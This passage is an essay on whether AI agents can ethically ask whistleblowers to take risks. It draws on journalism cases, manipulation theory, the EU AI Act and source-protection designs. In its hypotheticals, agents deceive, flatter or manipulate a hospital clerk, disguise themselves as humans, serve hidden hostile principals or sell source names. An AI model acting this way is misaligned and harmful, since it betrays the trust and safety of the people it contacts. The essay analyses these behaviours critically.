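Judith Miller's time in jail is a well-known example of a reporter sharing the danger. In 2005, a prosecutor was investigating who had told reporters that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA. Miller, a *New York Times* reporter, refused to tell a grand jury about her source, and a judge jailed her on 6 July. She spent 85 days in jail, although she had never written a story about Plame. Her source was Lewis "Scooter" Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. He had already signed a form releasing reporters from their promises of confidentiality, but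 Miller suspected he had signed under pressure. She agreed to testify only after he told her himself that he meant it. In 2007 she testified at his trial, where a jury convicted him of perjury and obstruction of justice.

Miller showed future sources that she would go to jail to keep a promise. She also refused to treat a signed form as real consent, whereas an agent that accepted the form would have given up the name much sooner. But her willingness to go to jail doesn't show whether she should have made the promise. Libby was a powerful official rather than a whistleblower, and critics saw the leak as an attack on Plame's husband, who had publicly disputed part of the government's case for invading Iraq. A reporter's employer may also be less determined than the reporter. In the same investigation, the publisher of *Time* handed over Matthew Cooper's notes while Cooper, its reporter, was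 still refusing to testify.

Shared danger might matter as evidence of sincerity, in which case other good evidence could replace it. It might also matter because it seems unfair to ask others to take risks you would never take yourself. An agent can't meet that standard, but neither do surgeons who ask for kidney donors, or most reporters. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Do Journalists Owe Their Sources—and Their Audiences?* notes that Reality Winner received a 63-month prison sentence for leaking a single document to The Intercept. Edward Snowden's leaks helped two newspapers win a Pulitzer Prize, while he had to flee the United States. The article says news organisations "don't generally consider this their problem", although a fund that was part of The Intercept did pay for Winner's defence. If sharing the danger were essential, much celebrated journalism would have been illegitimate,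 so it seems more reasonable to admire those who share the danger than to require it.

The demand for accountability is harder to dismiss. Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, defends it in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), written after the MJ Rathbun agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. In medicine, he writes, a justified decision can leave a "moral residue", a sense of responsibility that remains because no option could satisfy every obligation. Even if the request to the clerk was reasonable, someone would owe the clerk an explanation and some help if the hospital fired them. Schiavi argues that an agent can simulate regret but can't truly apologise, bear a penalty or repair the damage.

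He is probably too quick to dismiss an agent's ability to repair damage. An agent with a budget could hire the clerk a lawyer and spend months helping them look for work. But it would be spending its principal's money, and the principal could end the help by switching the agent off. No one knows whether being switched off would be a penalty for the agent.

Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) left more room for holding agents responsible. It noted that the law already holds corporations liable when it can't trace a harm to any one person's intentions, and suggested that the law might one day treat some agents similarly, perhaps with compulsory insurance. An insurer could replace the clerk's lost salary, but the clerk would still have nobody to ask why the agent had chosen them, or whether anyone had thought about what might happen.

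### When a named person answers for the request

The most promising reply is that the agent's principal can answer for what the agent asks, so the agent doesn't have to be accountable itself. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends that at least one human entity be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The word "direct" could leave sources unprotected. If the hospital fired the clerk, the agent's principal could say that the hospital had caused the harm. To protect sources, the rule would have to cover retaliation that the principal could have foreseen when the agent made its request.

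Schiavi proposes a more detailed arrangement, which includes an "answerability chain". The last column has examples of how it might apply to the clerk.

| Part | What Schiavi proposes | How it might apply to the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Authority envelope | Limits on what the agent may do, to whom and with what data, and on when it must stop or consult its owner | The agent may ask accounts staff about billing but not about patients, and must call in an editor if anyone mentions threats |
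| Human-of-record | A publicly named person who authorised those limits and remains answerable even if the agent exceeds them | An editor whom the clerk can telephone |
| Interrupt authority | That person's absolute right to pause or disable the agent | The editor can stop the agent in the middle of a conversation |
| Answerability chain | A traceable path from the agent's action back to the person who authorised it | The clerk can learn who allowed the message, who could have prevented it and who answers for it now |

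This would give the clerk much of what a reporter's source has, but it would need some changes because Schiavi designed it for agents that act in public. A full trace of the agent's actions would list everyone it had contacted, and the hospital would want that list. The principal could reduce that danger by recording who approved a request separately from who received it. An editor who stopped the agent halfway through a case might also leave a frightened source with nobody to talk to, so someone would have to take over.

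Human authorisation is less reassuring when the person who gave it is far removed from the agent's decisions. Suppose an editor tells an agent to look into hospital billing across a whole state. The agent picks the hospital, finds the clerk, decides to mention its 40 sources and writes the promise of secrecy. The editor authorised the agent but never considered whether this clerk should take this risk. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* warns that authorisation means less as the human decision gets further from the result. A user might approve 47 operations without seeing where they lead.

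It would be better for the editor to approve the request itself, after reading what the agent knows about the clerk and the likely dangers. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up more control, and favors systems over which humans keep some control. The agent could still search the public records and draft the message. An editor could probably approve only a few such requests a day, so the agent would lose much of its advantage in scale, but the number of sources would stay closer to what the newspaper could handle.

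A hidden principal is a more serious problem than a remote one. Some principals have honest reasons to hide. A law firm may have a duty of confidentiality to its client, and a newspaper may not want the hospital to learn of its story too soon. Still, the clerk can't agree to help someone without knowing who it is. An organisation that the clerk already trusts could check the principal and vouch for it, but only if it was willing to take responsibility for a mistake.

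It can be fair to let sources stay anonymous but not the people who approach them, because the clerk's safety depends on the principal's good faith. The Panama Papers source never revealed a name, but the reporters who accepted the files could check them, and their safety didn't depend on the source's good faith.

### Warmth, flattery and urgency

A principal that accepts responsibility for a request can still make it unfairly. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, through arguments or an offer they can refuse. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but they know it is happening. Manipulation influences their decision without their awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they think or feel.

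Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference with two groups of friends. You love martinis but really shouldn't drink, and the first group puts the finest martinis in front of you. You can see what they are doing, so they haven't manipulated you even if you give in. The second group knows that you worry about your weight. Without telling you why, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. This group has manipulated you, even though you agree that you shouldn't drink. By the same reasoning, an agent that used hidden methods to lead the clerk to a good decision would still be manipulating the clerk. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), describes the damage to a person's autonomy as a deeper harm than any financial loss.

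An agent can be open without explaining the psychology behind every sentence. For the clerk, the test would be whether what he or she would naturally assume about why the agent wrote something is true. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet, for example, understand roughly why it is there. But they would be right to feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put it there, hoping that smokers would turn to drink.

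Warmth passes this test if it is ordinary politeness. It fails if the agent has read the clerk's posts about a divorce and adopted a sympathetic manner because lonely people reply more often. The clerk probably wouldn't notice, since the sympathetic chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial collected personal information without a clear loss of trust. In Susser and colleagues' account, manipulation doesn't require this kind of targeting, but targeting makes it more effective and more worrying.

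Flattery can be deception, as when an agent tells the clerk that they are the only honest person in the department and sends the same sentence to 12 colleagues. Sincere praise is less objectionable. If the clerk has already challenged a false invoice, the agent can fairly call that brave. But past bravery isn't a reason to take another risk, and an agent that mentions it just before asking for documents may be hoping the clerk will want to live up to the compliment.

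Whether an agent can legitimately appeal to urgency depends largely on whether the deadline is real. If a court will hear the hospital's case on Friday, the clerk can confirm the date and take it into account. An invented deadline misleads the clerk and also takes away the time needed to discover that it is false. Even a real deadline can be a trick if the agent has known about it for weeks and mentions it only on the last day.

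Even the figure of 40 could be manipulative. Minnesota once truthfully told residents that 90% of people there paid their taxes. Susser and colleagues think this campaign may have been manipulative, because its purpose of encouraging people to follow the crowd may have been hidden. Mentioning the 40 sources could put the same kind of pressure on the clerk, so an honest agent would also say how many people had refused.

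Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues mention Anne Barnhill's view that a blatant guilt trip is manipulative. They reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. Suppose the agent writes, "If you stay silent, patients will keep suffering for your comfort." The pressure is open, and the claim may be partly true. Whether or not we call it manipulation, it seems cruel to write this to someone who may be choosing between protecting their patients and paying their rent.

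The definition also fits AI less well because Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden. An agent that tries thousands of messages might settle on the wording that gets the most replies without anyone, perhaps including the agent, intending to exploit a weakness. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as influence exerted without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons. On that view, a principal that measured only replies would be at fault even if it never looked at how the agent got them.

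### Whether human reporters do any better

Janet Malcolm opened *The Journalist and the Murderer* (1990) by calling what journalists do "morally indefensible". Her example was Joe McGinniss, who joined the defence team of Jeffrey MacDonald, a doctor on trial for killing his wife and two daughters, to write a book about the case. A jury convicted MacDonald in 1979. McGinniss came to think he was guilty, but for years kept writing him friendly letters that suggested otherwise. MacDonald learned what McGinniss really thought when the book came out, and sued. Five of the six jurors sided with MacDonald, the trial ended without a verdict, and McGinniss settled for $325,000.

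Malcolm's one extreme case can't support a claim about every journalist. MacDonald was also the subject of the book, not a confidential source, and he wanted the publicity. But Malcolm was right that a reporter's friendliness often serves a purpose that the other person doesn't fully see, so it's unfair to condemn an agent for politeness we would accept from a reporter. That doesn't excuse deception by either of them, and an agent could send misleading letters to thousands of people at once, while McGinniss had to write to one man at a time.

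Professional codes offer some protection. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to weigh the public's need for information against the harm it may cause, and to take particular care with sources who are inexperienced or can't give consent. Reporters should also be cautious about making promises, but keep the ones they make. Britain's National Union of Journalists tells its members to use honest and open methods, except in investigations that are overwhelmingly in the public interest and can't succeed any other way.

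An agent could follow all these rules and still leave the clerk badly informed. Neither code explicitly requires warning a source about prosecution or dismissal, or turning down documents from someone who hasn't understood the danger. The American code is also voluntary. James Risen's habit of sending would-be sources home to think goes further than either code, and it would be easy to require an agent to do the same every time. The clerk may never have dealt with an investigator before, and so may be the kind of inexperienced source the American code refers to.

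### What European law requires

The European Union has legislated on parts of this debate. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers of AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers are organisations that develop AI systems, or have them developed, and supply or use them under their own name, so a newspaper that built its own agent would be a provider.

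The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that write to people while carrying out a task. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, no later than its first contact with a person. It must also disclose that it is artificial whenever someone asks. It is not enough for the agent to call itself an "assistant" or for the terms and conditions to mention that it is artificial. The guidelines suggest digital credentials as one way for an agent to prove its identity. According to the law firm CMS's guide *EU AI Act transparency real world examples*, breaking the transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

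The duty to name the principal matters most to the clerk, but it may be the least secure. Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty to name the principal comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A reporter can also easily avoid the duty by properly reviewing each message and sending it as the clerk's main contact, even if an AI wrote every word. That may be reasonable, because the clerk would then have a person to hold responsible.

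The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has been in place since 2 February 2025, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, records. It covers techniques that work below the level of awareness, as well as purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

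1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses one of these techniques.
3. The technique distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

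If the clerk worked in an EU hospital, an agent that invented its 40 sources might well break this law. The claim would be deceptive, and the clerk might not have handed over the documents without it. Significant harm includes serious damage to a person's financial interests, according to the Act's text in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, so losing a career should count. The principal could still argue that the clerk would have come forward anyway. If it lost, it could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

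The ban doesn't prevent an honest agent from asking for a dangerous favour. It also doesn't clearly cover flattery, because the Commission says that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly. *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, from Inside Privacy, explains that distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion". But the ban is usefully broader than Susser and colleagues' definition, because it applies if the distortion is either the objective or the effect of the technique. The guidelines also don't require any human to have intended to deceive, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. A principal therefore couldn't escape the ban just by showing that the agent had found the technique by itself.

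### Four hard cases

The easiest case to justify is probably a source who has already decided to leak. If the clerk contacts the agent with the files ready to send, the agent isn't asking for a sacrifice. Refusing to help might be worse, since the clerk could post the documents online with their name still in the metadata. The agent could explain how to remove the name and suggest a lawyer. Asking for more documents afterwards is harder to justify. Edwards's determination to leak some documents didn't make her responsible for Leopold's later requests, and each one needed its own justification.

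Suppose the agent really has protected all 40 of its sources, but works for a hostile state's intelligence service. Intelligence services have good reasons to protect people who give them secrets. This one wants the hospital's files because they show which politicians have had embarrassing treatments. If the agent claims to work for a newspaper, a tactic spies call false-flag recruitment, the clerk can't give informed consent. European disclosure rules would be little help, because a hostile service would ignore them.

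If the same agent told the clerk exactly whom it worked for and what it wanted, and then kept every promise, it would meet all the conditions in the first premise. Helping it would still be wrong, because the patients never agreed to let a foreign state use their records. The argument in favour of permission therefore needs another condition, that the purpose be good enough to justify the harm to everyone affected, and a reputation for protecting sources is not evidence that the purpose is that good.

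An agent might also hide that it is an AI to protect the source. If the hospital might be scanning its staff's messages for signs of investigative agents, the agent could pose as an old school friend asking about a reunion. Journalists have long argued about similar disguises. In the 1970s, *Chicago Sun-Times* reporters ran a tavern to catch inspectors taking bribes, and the Pulitzer board denied them a prize because of the deception. Ben Bradlee wrote that "truth-telling enterprises should not engage in such tactics", according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

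But the inspectors in Chicago were suspected of wrongdoing, whereas the clerk is the person the agent is supposed to protect. It may be right to hide the agent from the hospital, but not from the clerk, who needs to know what might be storing their words. The disguise would probably also be unlawful in the EU. The duty to disclose has an exception for AI systems that the law authorises to investigate crimes, such as the undercover AI agent the Commission gives as an example, but no exception for journalists. A human reporter could send the first message instead, and tell the clerk about the agent once they had a safe way to talk.

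The clerk's consent does least to justify the request when the danger falls on their family. Babita Deokaran's killers shot her just after she had taken her daughter to school, and they could easily have hurt the child too. Parents often make decisions that affect their children, such as leaving a job or joining the fire service, so a possible loss of income doesn't rule out asking the clerk to take a risk. But the clerk can't accept a threat of violence on a child's behalf, even though they may accept it for themselves.

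Another adult in the household could agree to the risk for themselves, but only if the clerk told them. Telling them would let one more person expose the clerk, and might make that person a witness. An agent that urged the clerk to tell nobody would be asking the clerk to endanger a partner without the partner's knowledge, so it should leave that choice to the clerk. If violence against the family seemed a real possibility, the agent should not ask for the documents. It could look for the same evidence in public payment records, and put the clerk in touch with a lawyer who could arrange protection before anyone discussed what the clerk knew.

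## How to prevent earned trust from being exploited

An honest principal would stop its agent from asking for documents in a case like that, but a dishonest one could claim to have the same policy. The clerk therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the good intentions of whoever sent the message. Some measures make an agent's good reputation harder to fake, sell or betray, though most of these are still proposals. Others reduce what a source has to entrust to an agent, and newsrooms and whistleblower organisations already use several methods of this kind.

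### Tying an agent to its principal

Anyone can claim to work for a newspaper, so an agent that does needs a way to prove it. No widely accepted system for this exists. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet. They list identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure.

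A newspaper could still vouch for its own agents. The Guardian already does something similar for its journalists through CoverDrop, a messaging system that it developed with the University of Cambridge and built into its news app. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, describe a chain of digital keys in which each key signs the next:

1. The newspaper creates a master key on an offline computer, seals copies in tamper-proof bags, and replaces the key every year.
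2. The master key signs another key, which the newspaper uses to approve individual journalists.
3. The approval key signs each journalist's identity key.
4. The identity key signs the short-lived keys that protect messages.

The newspaper can also print a fingerprint of the master key in its paper edition, so readers can check the key without relying on the internet.

The newspaper could sign an agent's key in the same way. If it also signed a statement of which model and instructions the agent was using, the clerk could check whether they had changed since the earlier cases. These signatures would stop strangers from impersonating the agent, and the newspaper could withdraw its approval if someone stole or sold the account. The newspaper would have to guard its keys and act quickly when something went wrong.

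A signature doesn't show that the signer deserves trust. The Wire by Acutus, the site whose agents reportedly posed as human reporters, could have signed its agents' keys too. The clerk would also need to look up the newspaper's details independently, because an impostor could supply its own telephone number.

### When a record should expire

If 28 of the agent's 40 clean cases came before its latest change of model, an auditor could ignore them and count only the last 12. The upper bound on the chance of exposure would then rise from 7% to 22%. Counting each older case as half a case would give the equivalent of 26 cases and a bound of 11%. One half is arbitrary, but the newspaper could justify a weight by testing both versions of the agent on the same invented hard cases. If the agent changed owners, the new owner should start with no clean cases.

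Discounting old cases stops a buyer or a careless developer from benefiting from a record that no longer applies. But it also penalises updates that fix security flaws, and a principal might postpone such an update to avoid lowering its number. Letting the principal keep its own separate record would reduce that temptation. Exposures should normally stay on the record after an update, or changing the model would become an easy way to whitewash it.

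Somebody also has to notice the change. The principal knows when it has edited the instructions, but it has the most to gain from keeping quiet.

### Stakes and liability

A principal could deter betrayal by depositing a stake that it would forfeit for misconduct, as in Gatta and colleagues' model. If the clerk's name would sell for $5,000 and only one betrayal in five is discovered, the stake has to exceed $25,000. A newspaper protecting 40 sources at once would have to tie up more than $1 million. At an interest rate of 5%, that would cost it more than $50,000 a year, which could be too much for a small newsroom.

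A clerk who lost $60,000 a year would lose $600,000 over ten years, and a $25,000 stake would cover only about five months of that. Making the principal legally liable for the whole loss would help, as it helped Dan Cohen, who won $200,000 over a newspaper's broken promise. But money can't make an employer forget the clerk's name or undo a killing like Babita Deokaran's.

Collecting the money would be hard too. The clerk would have to prove that the agent, and not a computer log or a colleague, had revealed their name, and might have to confirm publicly that they were the source. The hospital could also invent a betrayed source to make an honest agent forfeit its stake. Setting money aside in advance for a lawyer and several months' salary may be more useful. The principal would pay it if the clerk suffered retaliation, whoever was at fault.

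### Asking earlier sources what happened

Stakes and records both depend on people finding out about betrayals. An independent organisation, such as a charity that supports whistleblowers, could ask sources six months, two years and five years after publication whether they had lost a job, faced charges or received threats, and whether the agent had kept its promises. If this raised the share of exposures that become known from one in five to four in five, the upper bound on the exposure rate after 40 clean cases would fall from 36% to 9%.

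To contact the sources, however, the organisation would need a list of them, which would be as dangerous as the agent's own list. It could instead have the agent give every source the organisation's address before they hand anything over, and wait for them to get in touch. The organisation would then need no list, but it would rely on frightened people to make the effort, and a dishonest agent might not pass on the address.

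### Handing over to a person

An agent can search public records and explain an investigation without learning anything that could endanger the clerk. An editor or lawyer could take over before the clerk gives a name or sends a document. The agent would then have little to leak or sell, and the clerk would have a person to question. The five editors and reporters at The Guardian interviewed for CoverDrop all preferred to build trust with sources by meeting them in person.

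The clerk would be safest with their own lawyer, who owes duties to the clerk and can usually keep their conversations privileged. An editor can vouch for the agent but also has an interest in getting the story.

A handover to a person would limit how many sources the agent could recruit, as would having an editor approve each request. But it works only if that person is careful. Jason Leopold, a human journalist, made promises to Natalie Edwards that went well beyond what he controlled.

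### Capping what a reputation can put at risk

False ratings are hard to remove, as the measurements of ERC-8004 showed. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, try to limit the damage that false ratings can do without having to identify them. AgentValve, which they published in October, controls payments between AI agents. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others it has dealt with. A payment then works as follows:

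1. The payer finds one or more chains of trust that lead to the seller. Together, they must have enough unused trust to cover the payment.
2. The system makes the payment and reserves that trust, so that no other payment can rely on it.
3. If the payer is satisfied, the system releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from payer to seller worth the amount paid. If the payer complains, the reserved trust disappears permanently from every link in the chain.
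4. If the payer gives no feedback before a deadline, the system releases the trust without adding any.

A fraudster can create thousands of identities that trust one another without limit. But an honest payer's money can reach them only through a link from an honest participant to a dishonest one. If there are two such links, worth $10 each, honest participants can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. When Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 fake identities to their test networks, this limit did not change. Systems that set payment limits by the number or value of good reviews allowed 10,000 times as much money to be at risk. Newcomers can buy initial trust, but $100 of trust costs a non-refundable $100.

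An ordinary payment through AgentValve costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in fees. A bigger drawback is that the cap also blocks honest business. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, 44 of 100 test payments couldn't go through because there wasn't enough trust along any route. The cap also limits only what is at risk at one time, so a fraudster can steal up to the limit, earn or buy more trust, and steal again. If victims don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system restores the trust that made the fraud possible.

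For sources, the closest equivalent would be a cap on how many names an agent holds. A newspaper might allow five at a time. This would greatly reduce what the agent could gain by selling every name at once, which in the earlier example became worthwhile at 51 names. But the clerk could still be one of the five, and a source whose name gets out may lose everything they were trying to protect, which is much harder to recover from than a buyer's loss of $10.

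Two of AgentValve's rules would also be dangerous for sources. A source's silence shouldn't restore trust, because the source may be afraid or in prison. Satisfaction shouldn't restore it either, because an agent can expose the clerk years after the clerk has thanked it, whereas a buyer who has received a good translation has little left to lose. Each name should therefore count towards the cap until someone has confirmed its deletion. The tally would also have to be private, since AgentValve records payments and their routes on a public blockchain.

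The clerk could set their own cap by disclosing information in stages. They might first point to a suspicious payment in the hospital's published accounts, then see what the newspaper does with it before offering anything that only a few employees know.

### Collecting less and deleting it sooner

An agent can't reveal a source's name if it never had it. To establish that invoices are false, it may need the invoices but not the identity of the person who sent them. If it does need a name, it can delete the name when the case ends. Deleting encryption keys also helps protect sources. In CoverDrop, each journalist's software creates a new message key every day and deletes it after two weeks, so someone who later steals the device can't use those keys to decrypt messages they recorded earlier.

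Deletion protects the clerk against thieves, dishonest employees, future owners and any court order that arrives after the deletion. But the agent then couldn't warn the clerk about a new danger or ask what a document meant, and an auditor would find it harder to confirm that the 40 earlier sources existed. A judge can also forbid deletion, as one did to OpenAI.

The clerk cannot tell whether deletion has reached the developer's logs and every backup. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab is developing a form called MyPrivacyPolls Gray that passes a leak to a journalist's email without storing it on any server, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. The leak would still remain in the journalist's inbox.

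### Submitting documents anonymously

Many newsrooms accept documents through SecureDrop, which sources reach with Tor Browser. Tor passes a connection through several computers, so the newsroom can't see where it came from. If the newsroom doesn't know who sent a file, it can't sell the sender's name or give it to a court.

Anonymity makes the reporter's work slower and harder. At The Guardian, SecureDrop is so complicated that a small technical team runs it and passes messages to reporters. The journalists whom Hugenroth and colleagues interviewed said that sources rarely stay completely anonymous to the reporter, who may have to confirm, for example, that a source works where they claim to. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* (2026) advises newsrooms to consider, among other things, how likely a legal demand is and which channels their sources would realistically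 use, instead of recommending one channel for every newsroom.

Sources can also leave traces before they send anything. In September 2026, SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* added chatbots and search engines to the services that sources should avoid while logged in, because chat and search histories could be used as evidence.

These precautions work best if the source makes the first contact. If an agent writes to the clerk's hospital address, the message is stored on the hospital's server, and the clerk can't delete every copy. It would be safer for an investigative agent to advertise an anonymous channel to everyone who might know something than to single out one employee.

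### Hiding real messages among decoys

An employer or government that watches a clerk's internet traffic may learn that the clerk contacted a newspaper, even if it can't read the message. CoverDrop prevents this by having every copy of The Guardian's app regularly send an encrypted message of a fixed length. Nearly all of these are decoys, but if the clerk has written a message, the app sends that message in place of the next decoy.

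A server in the newspaper's building discards the decoys, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch that is always the same size. Each journalist's software downloads the batch and tries to open every message with its own key. The app also creates encrypted storage on every reader's phone, so finding it on the clerk's phone doesn't prove the clerk sent a message. This design gives users plausible deniability, meaning observers can't tell whether a given person was the source.

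According to the University of Cambridge, the Guardian first deployed the system in April 2025, and other newspapers can adopt it because the code is open source. Its messages travel slowly and hold about 800 characters. Light Blue Touchpaper's *CoverDrop*, a post by the original designers, explains that they had to keep message traffic low because ordinary readers' phones carry the decoys. The clerk could make contact this way but would need another way to send the documents.

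CoverDrop can't protect a phone infected with spyware that records the screen, and its protection depends on the newspaper not trying to unmask its sources. An AI agent could weaken that protection if the newspaper had it read messages on a developer's servers, because a copy of each message would leave the protected system. All the journalists interviewed were wary of cloud tools for a similar reason.

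### Waiting for a second person

The three founders of the non-profit Psst wanted to spare sources from coming forward alone. Co-founder Jennifer Gibson gave the example, in CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), of three people at Meta who each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or civil society group, and the story never came out.

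Psst lets people deposit what they know in a digital safe. They can choose to keep the information encrypted unless someone else submits something related. If there is a match, the depositors can get privileged advice from a lawyer, and Psst can take their combined story to a journalist it trusts. Having two sources strengthens the evidence and makes either one harder to identify from the story.

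In its first year, Psst received about 100 requests for help and 55 deposits, and found at least one match, GIJN reports. Matches are likely to remain rare until many more people use it, and the fraud would continue while the clerk waited for one. If nine of the clerk's colleagues also knew about the fraud and each had a 5% chance of making a deposit, the clerk would have a 37% chance of a match. With three such colleagues, the chance would be 14%.

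Matching also requires someone to collect everyone's concerns in one place, which thieves would want to steal. A hospital manager could deposit a false concern to find out whether anyone else had reported the fraud. A lawyer could reduce this danger by checking both people before telling either about the match. For now, Psst accepts disclosures only from the technology industry and government agencies, so the clerk might qualify only if the hospital were public.

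### Hardware that proves what is running

Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. Before sending anything, the clerk's phone could check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of software that outside experts had reviewed. This check could reveal that the agent's instructions had changed, and the sealed memory could keep the developer's staff from reading messages.

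CoverDrop's original design used a version of this technology, Intel's SGX, on its servers. The Guardian's 2025 version did not use it, though Hugenroth and colleagues planned to add it as an extra defence. Such hardware warrants caution because researchers have broken it several times. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted the keys that SGX processors used to sign their proofs, which would have let an attacker forge them. In 2025, researchers extracted similar keys from newer systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a principal has if it runs its own server.

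Even perfect hardware would prove only which program was running. That program might still hint at the clerk's identity in response to a clever question, as the agents in *Trilemma* did, or pass the name to its principal because its instructions required it.

### Leaving the employer in doubt

An investigator can keep every message secret and still expose a source by acting on what the source said. If auditors arrive at the hospital a week after the clerk reports the fraud, and only a few people knew about it, the hospital can guess who talked. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes letting chance partly decide whom to audit, so that an audit could have happened without the report.

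Imagine that auditors have a 10% chance of visiting the hospital if the clerk says nothing and a 30% chance if the clerk reports. Beforehand, the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that the clerk will report. When it sees an audit, it should revise that figure to:

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.110 ≈ 14%

In 1,000 cases like this, 50 employees would report and 15 audits would follow. The other 950 would keep quiet, but 95 audits would happen in those cases anyway. An employer that fired an employee because of an audit would fire someone who had kept quiet about six times out of seven.

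The clerk is in more danger if the hospital already suspects them. If it initially thought the clerk was 50% likely to be the source, perhaps because only two people could have known, an audit would raise this to 75%. Some employers would also punish a person they thought was 14% likely to be the source.

Richter and Kusner measure the strength of the protection with a number, δ, which is the most that one report can change the probability of anything the employer might see in the pattern of audits. In this example, δ is 0.2, the gap between 10% and 30%. They prove that watching the audits can't improve the employer's chance of guessing correctly whether someone filed a particular report by more than δ/2, or ten percentage points here. If the hospital starts with a 50% suspicion, watching the audits raises its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 60%, the maximum the proof allows.

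A small δ isn't enough by itself. It would also be 0.2 if auditors came 20% of the time with the clerk's report and never without it, but then any audit would prove that the clerk had reported. Richter and Kusner's method avoids this certainty by adding random noise to the number of reports about each organisation. The auditor then audits the organisation with the highest result and resets its count to zero.

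With δ at 0.2 and a single choice between two hospitals, the noise would typically add or subtract about two reports. The auditor would pick a hospital with one report over a hospital with none 64% of the time, and 96% of the time if the first hospital had five reports. The choice therefore depends little on any one person's report but heavily on several together.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a wrongdoer who can threaten to punish a potential whistleblower if the authorities step in. If the authorities respond too readily to reports, each intervention helps the wrongdoer target those threats, and people stop reporting. The authorities may therefore learn more by acting on reports less predictably.

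Richter and Kusner trace one way of doing this to randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. In their version, the auditor sometimes ignores the reports and chooses at random. They prove that, for a given δ, this can never beat choosing entirely at random by more than δ. With ten hospitals and a δ of 0.2, the auditor would pick the hospital with the most reports at most 30% of the time, even if it had hundreds of reports. Adding noise to the counts works better as reports accumulate, but sources have to trust the auditor with their real reports, whereas earlier schemes altered each report before the auditor saw it.

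A related method has worked in a real workplace. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues surveyed workers (2,245 of them, according to VoxDev) at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some of the workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. Compared with direct questioning, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%.

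Trying to build rapport with the workers did not increase reporting. Answering a survey is much less dangerous than handing over documents, but if sources respond as the workers did, an agent would do more good by making the clerk safer than by being friendlier. An organisation that follows up with an agent's earlier sources could use the same method to make them more willing to answer.

Deniability means that auditors will sometimes examine hospitals that nobody has complained about, and that the clerk will take a risk to raise the chance of an audit by at most 20 percentage points. A newspaper can't accuse hospitals of fraud at random, but it could request billing records from a few randomly chosen hospitals each month, so that a request wouldn't show that anyone at the hospital had talked.

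Richter and Kusner tested their method only in simulations. The protection weakens if the same person keeps reporting, and three reports could change the chance of an audit by up to 60 percentage points. The method also doesn't hide the kind of computer logs that led investigators to Edwards.

### What the clerk can do

The clerk can leave the message unanswered, look up the newspaper's telephone number on a personal device, and ask an editor whether the newspaper runs the agent. They can also see a lawyer before deciding anything. The clerk can take these steps alone, even though they can't make the agent's principal deposit a stake or persuade auditors to act at random. If they then send a first tip through an anonymous channel, without their name or any detail that only a few people know, their safety will depend very little on the agent's 40 earlier cases.

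| Failure | Measures that help most | What they leave open | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal for gain | Stakes, a cap on stored names, deletion | A buyer may offer more than the stake | Ask how many names the agent holds and when it deletes them |
| False ratings | Follow-up by an independent organisation, limits like AgentValve's | Betrayals that sources never notice | Ignore the figure of 40 unless an outsider has checked it |
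| Impersonation | Keys signed by the principal | A dishonest principal can sign keys too | Call the newspaper on a number found independently |
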